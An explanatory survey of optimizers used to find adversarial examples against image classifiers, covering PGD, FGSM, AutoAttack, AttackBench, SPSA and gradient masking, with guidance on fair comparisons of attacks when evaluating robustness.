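# Optimizers other than projected gradient descent for finding adversarial examples

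## What the attacker maximizes and how PGD does it

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. Small changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can make it return the wrong label. A picture changed in this way is an adversarial example. A classifier is robust to the extent that it keeps the right label under such changes. To measure robustness, evaluators run an optimization algorithm on each test picture to search for a change, within a fixed limit, that causes a wrong label. They then count the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. The usual algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD). Whether any of the many alternatives is worth running depends on the problem the algorithm has to solve and on how well PGD already solves it.

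### The search problem

An image x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and y is its true label. In CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 color images in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three color channels, so d is 3,072. The classifier computes one score per class, the logits z₁ to z_K, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, chosen from the set S of allowed perturbations. An L-infinity limit caps the absolute value of each entry of δ at ε, and an L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of δ at ε. In both cases, the entries of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1. The usual values of ε on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2.

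Given a loss L that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label, the attacker wants

max L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) calls this the inner maximization because it is nested inside the problem of training a network whose worst-case loss is small on average. During an evaluation, the network stays fixed and the search runs separately for each image.

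True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every δ in S. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, note that checking every δ is computationally intractable in general, so evaluators report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular attack. If an attack finds an error, anyone can confirm it by running the altered image through the model. When it finds none, the model may be robust on that image or the attack may have missed an error, a distinction that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats as central. Reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and between two valid attacks on the same model and perturbation set, the one with the lower figure gives the better estimate.

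Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation in the set changes the label, gives a lower bound. The developers of one model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, reported 96.38% robust accuracy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lowered that to 93.96% with AutoAttack, a fixed group of four attacks. The model's certificate guarantees 93.32%, so the original figure was at least 2.4 points too high, and no future attack can lower the AutoAttack figure by more than 0.64 points. Certificates are rarely this tight, so for most models nobody knows how far the true robust accuracy is below the figure from the best attack.

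### Loss functions

The attacker cares about the predicted label, but a label flips all at once and has no slope to follow, so attacks climb a smoother substitute. The most common is the cross-entropy loss,

CE = −z_y + log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K),

which equals −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. Cross-entropy and misclassification can disagree. Suppose the true class has probability 0.40 and nine other classes share the rest equally: the label is correct and the loss is 0.92. If the true class has probability 0.45 and a single rival has 0.55, the label is wrong and the loss is only 0.80. An optimizer that climbs cross-entropy perfectly would prefer the first image.

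The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, avoids this. It subtracts the true class's logit from the highest logit among the other classes, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

Cross-entropy has a numerical weakness too. Its gradient is a sum of logit gradients whose weights all shrink toward zero as p_y approaches 1, and floating-point arithmetic then rounds them to exactly zero. Multiplying every logit by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defense in which almost every gradient entry was zero for this reason, and dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits so that rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss.

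The choice of loss matters a good deal. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum, at a step size of ε/4, on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. The average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. Although the last two averages are nearly equal, on individual models the margin loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. Changing only the loss can thus lower measured robust accuracy by about four points, which complicates comparisons that change both the loss and the optimizer.

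### One step, then many

In one case the inner maximization has an exact solution. Let the loss be linear in the perturbation, w·δ for some fixed list of weights w, with an L-infinity limit of ε. Then

w·δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ ≤ Σ |wᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ ε Σ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. Setting δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ) turns both inequalities into equalities. The gradient of the loss is w itself, so one gradient evaluation (a forward and a backward pass through the model) and one step along its sign reach the maximum. No other optimizer can improve on that result, however elaborate it is. The requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1 changes little: each pixel simply moves as far as it may in the direction of the sign. Differences between optimizers can only come from the ways in which a real loss bends inside the perturbation set.

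Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built an attack on this argument. They held that neural networks behave linearly enough for the linear solution to do damage, and proposed

δ = ε·sign(∇L),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. They named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For logistic regression, whose loss is an increasing function of a linear one, the method is exact. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. On a smooth nonlinear loss, according to a lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), the step falls short of the true maximum by an amount of order ε². The same reasoning under an L2 limit gives δ = ε·∇L/‖∇L‖₂, the gradient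 rescaled to length ε.

PGD takes smaller steps of size α and measures the gradient afresh after each one. With g for the gradient at the current point, the update is

- for L-infinity: δ ← P(δ + α·sign(g))
- for L2: δ ← P(δ + α·g/‖g‖₂)

P is the projection, which returns the nearest point in the perturbation set. For L-infinity, it clips each entry of δ to lie between −ε and ε. For L2, it shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. PGD then clips the pixels to their valid range. Evaluators usually start from a random point in the set, and many run the attack from several starts and count it as successful if any run succeeds.

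Extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, a procedure known as adversarial training, and obtained 87.3% accuracy on clean images. FGSM reduced that to 56.1%, seven PGD steps to 50.0% and twenty to 45.8%. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. Undefended models, those trained only on clean images, can be fooled in far fewer steps. Against one such ImageNet classifier, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps per image.

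Despite its name, projected gradient descent under an L-infinity limit increases the loss, and it steps along the sign of the gradient rather than the gradient itself. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) derives the sign step as the steepest direction when a step's length is its largest entry, as it is under an L-infinity limit. Plain gradient ascent is steepest only under Euclidean length. The difference can be large. Suppose one of 3,072 pixel values has gradient 1 and the rest have gradient 0.01. To first order, a sign step of size ε raises the loss by about 31.7ε. A plain gradient step scaled so that its largest entry is ε raises it by only about 1.3ε, because it barely changes the other pixel values. Plain steps can do as well if they are large enough for clipping to limit them, but a paper that compares its method with unsigned steps under an L-infinity limit is using a weak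 baseline.

### The universal first-order adversary

Much of PGD's reputation comes from an argument by Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and the final loss values clustered tightly with no outliers. The end points were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees, so the runs had reached many distinct maxima with almost the same loss.

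From this they inferred that PGD is a "universal" adversary among first-order methods, which use only gradients of the loss. They conjectured that such an attacker "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD", so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all first-order attackers. As further support, they reported that their trained networks held up about as well against other attacks. On the CIFAR-10 network, for instance, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps on the margin loss and 45.8% after 20 ordinary PGD steps.

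This is a conjecture about which maxima a search can reach with reasonable effort. Mądry and colleagues did not prove it, and they said that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist. They compared the situation to cryptography, where a scheme only has to resist attackers with limited computing time. The evidence is partly circular, because restarting PGD many times shows how consistent PGD is but does not quite show that a different gradient method would not find a higher loss. It also concerns only the cross-entropy loss, which need not track the number of errors.

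Later measurements support a weaker version of the conjecture. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein list a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. Auto-PGD (APGD), their PGD variant with momentum and an automatic step-size schedule, lowered it to 44.75% with the same cross-entropy loss, and the full AutoAttack lowered it to 44.04%. A gap of two or three points is arguably within what "significantly" allows. The gap was much larger for other models. For a 2020 defense by Zhang and Xu with a reported 68.7%, APGD measured a robust accuracy of 71.40% with cross-entropy but 37.54% with a version of the DLR loss that targets one chosen wrong class at a time. Both attacks use only gradients, so even if the conjecture holds for a single loss surface, it doesn't guarantee that PGD on cross-entropy finds most of the errors that gradients can lead to.

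### Where PGD can fall short

PGD has three weak points, and each has prompted its own family of alternatives.

PGD may fail because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become a poor guide to nearby errors even though those errors still exist. The zero gradients described above are one form of it. Taking more steps does not help, because every step relies on the same bad information.

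PGD can make slow progress even when its gradients are sound. Croce and Hein observed that the loss under fixed-step PGD levels off after a few iterations at most step sizes, so running more iterations helps little. Doldo and colleagues describe one cause: an L-infinity step of fixed size can overshoot, and projection then returns the perturbation to a point it has already visited. Without momentum or randomness, the attack then repeats the same loop until it runs out of iterations. Often this happens because there is no misclassified input within the perturbation limit, but an evaluator can't be sure of that from the loop alone.

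Finally, the projection may be slow to compute or unavailable. Clipping and rescaling take almost no computation, and for an L1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives a projection that needs little more than a sort. For a limit on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far pixel brightness has to move, each projection is itself an optimization problem. A limit on visual similarity as measured by a neural network generally has no projection formula.

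### AutoAttack as the reference

Most evaluations now set PGD beside AutoAttack or replace it with AutoAttack altogether. The standard version that Croce and Hein defined has four parts:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 iterations
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 iterations for each of nine target classes
- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine targets and 100 iterations each
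- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores, with 5,000 queries (single forward passes)

An image counts as broken if any of AutoAttack's four attacks breaks it, so the result is a union accuracy. Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance so that authors could not tune the attack badly, accidentally or deliberately. On 49 deterministic defended models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and it was more than 10 points lower in 13. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Its advantage over PGD also varies by dataset. On ImageNet, according to Doldo and colleagues, fixed-step PGD typically comes within 1% of AutoAttack's robust accuracy with much less computation.

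The ensemble is still the common standard for comparison. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of the clean accuracy that robust models give up, takes 98 CIFAR-10 models with an L-infinity limit from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) uses AutoAttack's variant for randomized models, which averages gradients over repeated passes, in this case 20, to cancel the model's internal randomness. It reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network that never saw adversarial examples in training, and it includes leaderboard figures from the standard version as context, not as a matched comparison.

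Some "AutoAttack" figures come from only part of the ensemble. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and attacks only a quarter of the test images to save computation, which gives scores about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's for the same models. Many of the gains that papers claim for new optimizers are no larger than this.

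## Judging whether another optimizer beats PGD

Papers that introduce an attack usually include a comparison in which it beats other attacks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, point out that these comparisons use different models, settings and numbers of passes through the model, which can unfairly favor one attack. When the claimed gain over PGD is half a point of robust accuracy, a small difference in setup can account for all of it. A reader therefore has to check which quantity improved and what else changed along with the optimizer.

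### What "better" can mean

Attack papers report several quantities as improvements, and only some of them bear on whether PGD missed an error.

| Quantity | What a gain means | Does it show an error that PGD missed? |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate or robust accuracy at a fixed ε | The attack breaks more images within the limit | Yes, if PGD had the same loss and budget |
| Mean loss | The average loss is higher | Not by itself |
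| Iterations to success | The attack needs fewer steps | No |
| Perturbation size | A smaller change is enough to flip the label | Only where PGD's perturbation exceeds ε and the rival's does not |
| Run time | The attack finishes sooner on given hardware | No |

Comparing optimizers by mean loss can mislead because cross-entropy has no upper bound. If the model already mislabels an image, lowering the true class's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss on that image by 4.6 but adds no error. Mean loss still matters when studying adversarial training, which minimizes average loss, not the number of errors.

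Perturbation size also needs checking, because an attack can find smaller perturbations than PGD without lowering robust accuracy any further. Suppose the limit is 8/255, and PGD makes the model misclassify an image with a change of 6/255 while a rival needs only 4/255. Both attacks succeed within the limit, so robust accuracy is the same. Size is the natural measure for attacks that have no limit and look for the smallest change that works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends reporting it for such attacks because their success rate should always be 100%.

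### Models that leave no room for a gain

On an undefended model, another optimizer can be faster than PGD but can find few errors that PGD misses. If PGD breaks 999 of 1,000 images, a perfect optimizer can break only one more. This was true of the early Frank-Wolfe results. In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018), PGD and the new attack both succeed on every image, so they differ only in iterations and perturbation size.

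Someone who has only an undefended model can lower ε until PGD breaks about half of the images, which leaves room for another optimizer to break more. An optimizer that beats PGD there may not beat it on an adversarially trained model, whose loss surface can have a different shape. A defended model with a tight certificate, such as the MNIST model described earlier, leaves little room to improve on PGD.

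### A fair comparison

The following procedure isolates the optimizer from everything else.

1. Use the same model, test images and perturbation set for both attacks, including the valid pixel range.
2. Run both optimizers on the same loss. If the new method comes with a new loss, run all four combinations of optimizer and loss. The optimizer's effect is the difference between two runs that share a loss.
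3. Start both attacks from the same points and allow the same number of restarts.
4. Give both the same number of forward and backward passes per image. Iterations are a poor unit because their cost varies: an attack that tries five step sizes at each iteration makes five extra forward passes. Restarts and internal searches count toward the total.
5. Tune PGD's step size with as much effort as went into the rival's settings. Try several fixed values and at least one schedule that shrinks the step, and do this on images outside the test set. An evaluator may also pick the best step size for each test image separately, but then every trial counts toward the budget.
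6. Count an image as broken if the model mislabels any point that the attack reached, not just the last one.
7. Double the number of iterations and repeat. Carlini and colleagues use this as a test of convergence: if the longer run breaks more images, the shorter one had not finished.
8. Save the outcome for every image as well as the average.

Step 7 distinguishes attacks that are faster than PGD from attacks that find errors PGD cannot. Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. So an optimizer that beats PGD after 20 gradient evaluations but only matches it after 1,000 saves computation without changing the robustness estimate. That saving can still be useful in adversarial training, which runs the attack at every training step.

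Another optimizer may also do badly because its code has a bug. Carlini and colleagues suggest first running any new attack on models with known weaknesses, including deliberately broken ones.

### Comparing attacks image by image

Averages hide which images each attack breaks. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model still labels image x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. For N images, two summaries are possible:

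- lowest accuracy from a single attack: minₐ (1/N) Σₓ c(a, x)
- union accuracy: (1/N) Σₓ minₐ c(a, x)

Union accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so it is never higher than accuracy against the strongest single attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend it, but note that the two figures are often very close in practice.

In an example with invented numbers, PGD and another optimizer attack the same 1,000 images using equal compute. Images that the model mislabels without any perturbation count as broken for both.

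| | Rival breaks the image | Rival fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD breaks the image | 465 | 15 | 480 |
| PGD fails | 20 | 500 | 520 |
| Total | 485 | 515 | 1,000 |

Robust accuracy is 52.0% under PGD and 51.5% under the rival, a gain of half a point. The table shows what these averages leave out, which is that exactly one of the two attacks succeeds on 35 images, the rival on 20 and PGD on 15. If each attack were equally likely to be the one that succeeds on each of these images, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time, so the result is weak evidence that the rival would also do better on new images.

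The 20 images that only the rival attack breaks are still real model errors. Together the two attacks break 500 images, so union accuracy is 50.0%, two points below PGD alone. But adding any second attack tends to lower union accuracy, even if it is just PGD from new random starts. The fair control uses the rival's compute budget for more PGD restarts.

Suppose those extra restarts break 12 of the 20 images and no others. PGD has now broken 492 images, for a robust accuracy of 50.8%, and adding the rival lowers this to 50.0%. The rival therefore contributes 8 images, or 0.8 points. Even this may be too high, because if each further restart still breaks new images, PGD would probably break some of the 8 too. Carlini and colleagues mention at least 10 random starting points as an effective number, and a plot of broken images against restarts shows whether the count has leveled off.

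### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare gradient-based attacks under the same conditions. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, including an undefended model for each dataset.

AttackBench allows each attack 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, which is enough for 1,000 gradient evaluations. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the cap, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack makes no further progress. AttackBench keeps the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, because many implementations return only the last one. PGD and other attacks that need a fixed ε run at ten values, chosen by doubling or halving and then by bisection. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so PGD gets about 100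 steps at each ε.

The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result of all attacks in the benchmark. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any attack found. These minimums define an ideal attack a*, whose robust accuracy falls to zero at some limit ε₀. Let ρ be the model's accuracy on clean images, and let A(a) be the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, from 0 to ε₀, for attack a. Then

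optimality(a) = (ρε₀ − A(a)) / (ρε₀ − A(a*)).

AttackBench scores an attack on each model. The score is 1 if the attack matches the best known perturbation on every image, and 0 if it finds no adversarial example within ε₀. AttackBench ranks attacks by their average score over models.

The area A(a) equals the average size of the perturbations the attack found, where sizes are capped at ε₀ and images the model already mislabels count as zero. Optimality is thus a rescaled average perturbation size, and the rescaling shrinks the differences between attacks. Suppose ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 40/255, and the average sizes are 10/255 for the ideal attack and 11/255 for a rival. The rival's perturbations are 10% larger on average, but its optimality is (36 − 11)/(36 − 10), or 96%.

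Under L-infinity limits on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD scored highest at 97.6%, and ordinary APGD scored 97.5%. The basic iterative method, which is nearly identical to PGD without the random start, scored 94.6%. On ImageNet, targeted APGD led with 99.2%, but the basic iterative method beat ordinary APGD, 98.0% to 97.0%. No attack reached 100% in any category, so combining attacks gives a better estimate than any one of them. Cinà and colleagues observed that nearly all top-ranked attacks normalize the gradient and that no first-placed attack used a fixed step size. Because this pattern comes from comparing whole attacks, it doesn't isolate the effect of the step size, but it is a good reason to include a shrinking schedule when tuning PGD.

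AttackBench is a limited test of optimizers because it runs every implementation with its default settings, which leaves PGD untuned, and omits gradient-free attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, add that it scores each attack in isolation and gives all of them the same budget. They instead divided a total budget among several attacks, repeatedly adding passes where these raised average optimality most per pass. In their largest L-infinity ensemble, 8,700 of the 12,000 passes went to random restarts of attacks already in the ensemble. For this norm, restarting an attack was often a better use of computation than adding another optimizer, at least among the few they considered.

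Scionis and colleagues' results also show that an attack can score well on optimality without finding more errors. On 13 models not used to build their ensemble, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's L-infinity optimality on 10, but matched or beat its robust accuracy at the standard ε on only 5. Four of those were ties, one of them at 0.0%, and the single win was by 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000. Part of the lead in optimality may come from the measurement. They ran AutoAttack at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines, which overstates the area under the curve wherever the true curve lies below those lines.

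### Common confounds

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) identify three recurring flaws in attack comparisons: mismatched models and metrics, unverified implementations and uneven budgets. AttackBench's own results contain clear cases of the last two. These flaws overlap with the usual reasons a new optimizer seems to beat PGD.

A changed loss is probably the easiest difference to overlook, and it can lower measured robust accuracy by several points on its own. In AttackBench, the original APGD code scored 39.1% on ImageNet under an L-infinity limit, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the DLR loss by default. They did not test whether the loss explains the whole gap. A paper could cite either version as "APGD".

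An attack can also outperform PGD because it has a better starting point rather than a better optimizer, and one learned attack changed both. Carlini and colleagues cite a finding that starting from a random offset can reduce the perturbation an attack needs by 10%. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can run PGD from the other attack's starting points.

The PGD baseline may be badly tuned or implemented. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in AttackBench, the versions of PGD in five libraries had L-infinity optimality scores of 85.1%, 85.3%, 85.4%, 96.5% and 97.3%. The original APGD scored 99.0%, so its lead over PGD ranges from 1.7 to 13.9 points depending on the library. Another library's version of APGD stopped after a single forward pass on the same model, a problem that might not be visible in a table of success rates alone.

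Compute budgets can differ unintentionally. Under an L1 limit on CIFAR-10, APGD's optimality was 90.9% in the original code but 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues traced the drop to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the 2,000-pass budget before the attack could try smaller values of ε. If the comparison had counted only iterations per run, the same default would have given the attack up to five times as much computation and made it look stronger.

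Small test subsets add noise. With 1,000 images, each image accounts for 0.1 points of robust accuracy. For a model with robust accuracy near 50%, the figure from a random subset of this size has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so results from two papers that used different subsets can differ by more than most claimed gains. Running both attacks on the same images removes this source of difference. Cinà and colleagues found that researchers often choose subsets arbitrarily and that others can't easily reconstruct them, so AttackBench stores a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of every image to confirm that two attacks were run on the same ones.

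## Using a gradient-free attack to test whether gradients mislead PGD

To check whether misleading gradients are causing PGD to fail, evaluators also run an attack that uses only the model's outputs. A common choice is simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates a gradient from queries. Another gradient-based attack can't serve as this check, because it relies on the same gradients as PGD and may fail on the same images.

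### What makes gradients misleading

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call a model obscured to an attack when it has errors the attack misses. They define obscurity as the true worst-case loss, averaged over images, minus the loss the attack reaches. Gradient masking is obscurity toward attacks that follow gradients. In Gomes's (2022) description, in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, real robustness moves the decision boundary, where the label changes, farther from the image, while masking leaves the boundary in place and turns the gradient away from it.

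Oversized logits, described earlier, are one cause of masking. There are several others:

- **A step with no useful derivative.** Some defenses compress each image with JPEG before classifying it. Compression rounds numbers, and a rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.
- **A very long computation.** PixelDefend, a 2017 defense, first adjusts each image over many steps to make it more probable under a generative model of images. Gradients shrink toward zero on their way back through all those steps.
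- **Randomness.** If the model resizes or pads each image at random, every pass gives a different gradient.
- **Training on weak attacks.** A network can learn to mask its gradients without any component designed to do so.

Gomes gives a clear example of the last cause. A CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255 was more accurate on FGSM images at the same limit (88.5%) than on clean images (71.0%), but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. In networks like this one, the loss rises sharply very close to the image and then falls again, so a single long step overshoots the peak. PGD's shorter steps overcame this problem here, but they don't always.

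A gradient describes the loss only in an infinitely small neighborhood, whereas a query-based attack compares the loss at points some distance apart. Take a loss in one variable, L(t) = t + 0.001·sin(10,000t), which climbs steadily but has tiny ripples. At t = π/10,000 its slope is 1 − 10 = −9, so a gradient attack steps the wrong way. Comparing the loss at 0.01 on either side gives

[L(t + 0.01) − L(t − 0.01)] / 0.02 ≈ 1.05,

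which has the right sign and nearly the right size. The same comparison works on a staircase, provided the two points are more than one stair apart.

### SPSA step by step

SPSA is a general optimization method from 1992 that Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack. In the description below, L is the margin loss and x is the current perturbed image.

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set.
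2. Draw n random vectors v₁ to vₙ. Each has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
3. For each vector, query the model on both sides of x and compute the slope sᵢ = [L(x + c·vᵢ) − L(x − c·vᵢ)] / (2c), where c is a small probe size.
4. Average the results into a gradient estimate, ĝ = (1/n) Σ sᵢvᵢ.
5. Pass ĝ to Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of each entry of the gradient and of its square. It moves each pixel value by the step size times the first average divided by the square root of the second.
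6. Project the result back into the perturbation set and the valid pixel range, then return to step 2.

To see why ĝ approximates the gradient g, suppose the loss is close to linear over the probe distance. Then sᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼvᵢⱼ, and multiplying by the k-th entry of vᵢ gives

sᵢvᵢₖ = gₖ + Σⱼ≠ₖ gⱼvᵢⱼvᵢₖ.

Each product vᵢⱼvᵢₖ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the sum averages to zero over many vectors and leaves gₖ. With n vectors, the remaining noise is about √(d/n) times the size of a typical gradient entry. For 8,192 vectors, that ratio is 0.6 for a CIFAR-10 image and 4.3 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. A single ImageNet estimate is therefore mostly noise, and the attack depends on averaging over many steps, which Adam's running average helps with. Adam's first step moves every pixel value by about the step size in the direction given by the sign of its estimated gradient,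 much like a PGD step under an L-infinity limit.

Uesato and colleagues set both the probe size and Adam's step size to 0.01, with n = 8,192 vectors per iteration and at most 100 iterations. They stopped early once the true class's logit was at least 5 below the highest other logit. With two queries per vector, a full run uses about 1.6 million queries per image, although many runs finished in fewer than ten iterations.

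Natural evolution strategies (NES), an estimator that comes from evolutionary optimization, differs only in the random vectors. It draws each entry of uᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and computes

ĝ = (1/(2nσ)) Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ,

where σ plays the role of c. In expectation, this is the exact gradient of the loss averaged over Gaussian noise around x, and that average has a slope even where the loss itself is a staircase. Strictly, SPSA divides each slope by the entries of vᵢ where NES multiplies. Dividing by +1 or −1 is the same as multiplying, but Gaussian entries can be close to zero and would make the quotient explode.

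In practice the two estimators perform almost identically. Uesato and colleagues ran both on an undefended ImageNet classifier at ε = 2/255, using 100 images and up to 300 iterations. They also ran ZOO, which estimates the slope for one pixel value at a time, but left out the shortcuts its developers used on ImageNet. The figures are the accuracy that remained after each attack.

| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
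|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The number of estimates matters far more than the choice between SPSA and NES. With 256 estimates per step, SPSA left 29% accuracy on an undefended model, so a check this small could easily miss masking on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 needs fewer queries, and SPSA cut an undefended model's accuracy there to below 5% after 2,048.

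### The defenses that failed in 2018

Uesato and colleagues then re-evaluated four published defenses and one adversarially trained network. They used 1,000 test images for each, except PixelDefend, which required so much computation that they used only 100.

| Defense | Dataset and ε | Accuracy under the earlier kind of attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% (SPSA) |
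| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% (SPSA) |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% (PGD) |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% (averaged gradients) |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 51% (SPSA) |

SPSA caused only two of the four collapses. The denoising network is differentiable end to end, and ordinary PGD through the whole model broke it. Its earlier 75% score came from a transfer attack, in which the evaluator builds adversarial examples on a different model (here the undefended classifier) and tests them on the defended one. The score was high because that attack was weak, not because the gradients were bad. The earlier figures for JPEG compression and PixelDefend also came from transfer attacks, so the drops in those rows show that SPSA can attack a complete model when PGD has no usable gradient, but they don't measure SPSA's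 advantage over PGD.

Each query to PixelDefend runs its own optimization, so a long SPSA attack takes a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues warned that more computation might find still more errors.

On the adversarially trained network, by contrast, SPSA left 51% accuracy and PGD left 47%. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only two images in 1,000, and by these figures PGD must have succeeded where SPSA failed on about 42. The two attacks also reached similar final margin losses on almost every image. Uesato and colleagues took this as support for the view that PGD is nearly optimal on differentiable classifiers, though they called the evidence "far from conclusive".

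### Reading the result

Carlini and colleagues state this pattern as a rule. An attacker with full access to the model can do everything that a query-only attacker can, so gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones. They should do worse on average, and they should break very few images that gradient-based attacks don't. If a gradient-free attack does better, that is strong evidence of gradient masking.

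Comparing average success rates alone can miss gradient masking. Suppose PGD breaks 530 of 1,000 images and SPSA breaks 490. If PGD missed only two of SPSA's 490, there is little to worry about, but if it missed 80, its gradients are probably failing on part of the test set, even though the averages are the same. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether such images have something in common.

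When SPSA exposes gradient masking, the accuracy it measures is a valid but probably loose upper bound on robust accuracy, and the next step is to repair the gradient attack. If the model includes a non-differentiable step that barely changes the image, such as denoising, the evaluator can run the step normally on the forward pass and treat it as the identity function on the backward pass. Another repair is to change the loss. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) adds the squared distance between the model's output probabilities on the clean and perturbed images, then reduces the weight of this term to zero during the attack. The added term made the loss surface of an FGSM-trained network smoother.

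If SPSA does worse than PGD, the evaluator learns less. SPSA may have been too weak to find the errors, or both attacks may have missed them for a reason unrelated to gradients.

### When both attacks miss the same errors

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, used SPSA to check their strongest CIFAR-10 network, which they had adversarially trained with 200,000 extra unlabeled images. At 8/255, the network's accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA with a batch size of 8,192 and 40 iterations, and 61.1% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts. SPSA beat PGD on relatively few images, and the two attacks usually reached similar losses, so there was little sign that the gradients were misleading PGD.

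Both figures were still too high. The MultiTargeted attack, which runs PGD separately toward each wrong class, left accuracy at 56.3%, so PGD had missed errors on at least 4.8% of the images. The 2019 paper plots the loss around four images that MultiTargeted broke and PGD did not. The surfaces were fairly smooth, but from much of the perturbation set, climbing the loss took PGD toward a different region from the one that contained the error. SPSA climbs the same loss, so comparing it with PGD can reveal bad gradients but not a poor choice of loss.

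In a starker case from Gomes's measurements, two defenses that change how a network is trained, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, each scored about the same under PGD as under SPSA but far lower under AutoAttack. The table compares them with a network that Gomes trained on PGD examples and one trained on clean images with clipped parameter updates. All figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

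| Training method | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Clipped updates | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples at 8/255 | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |

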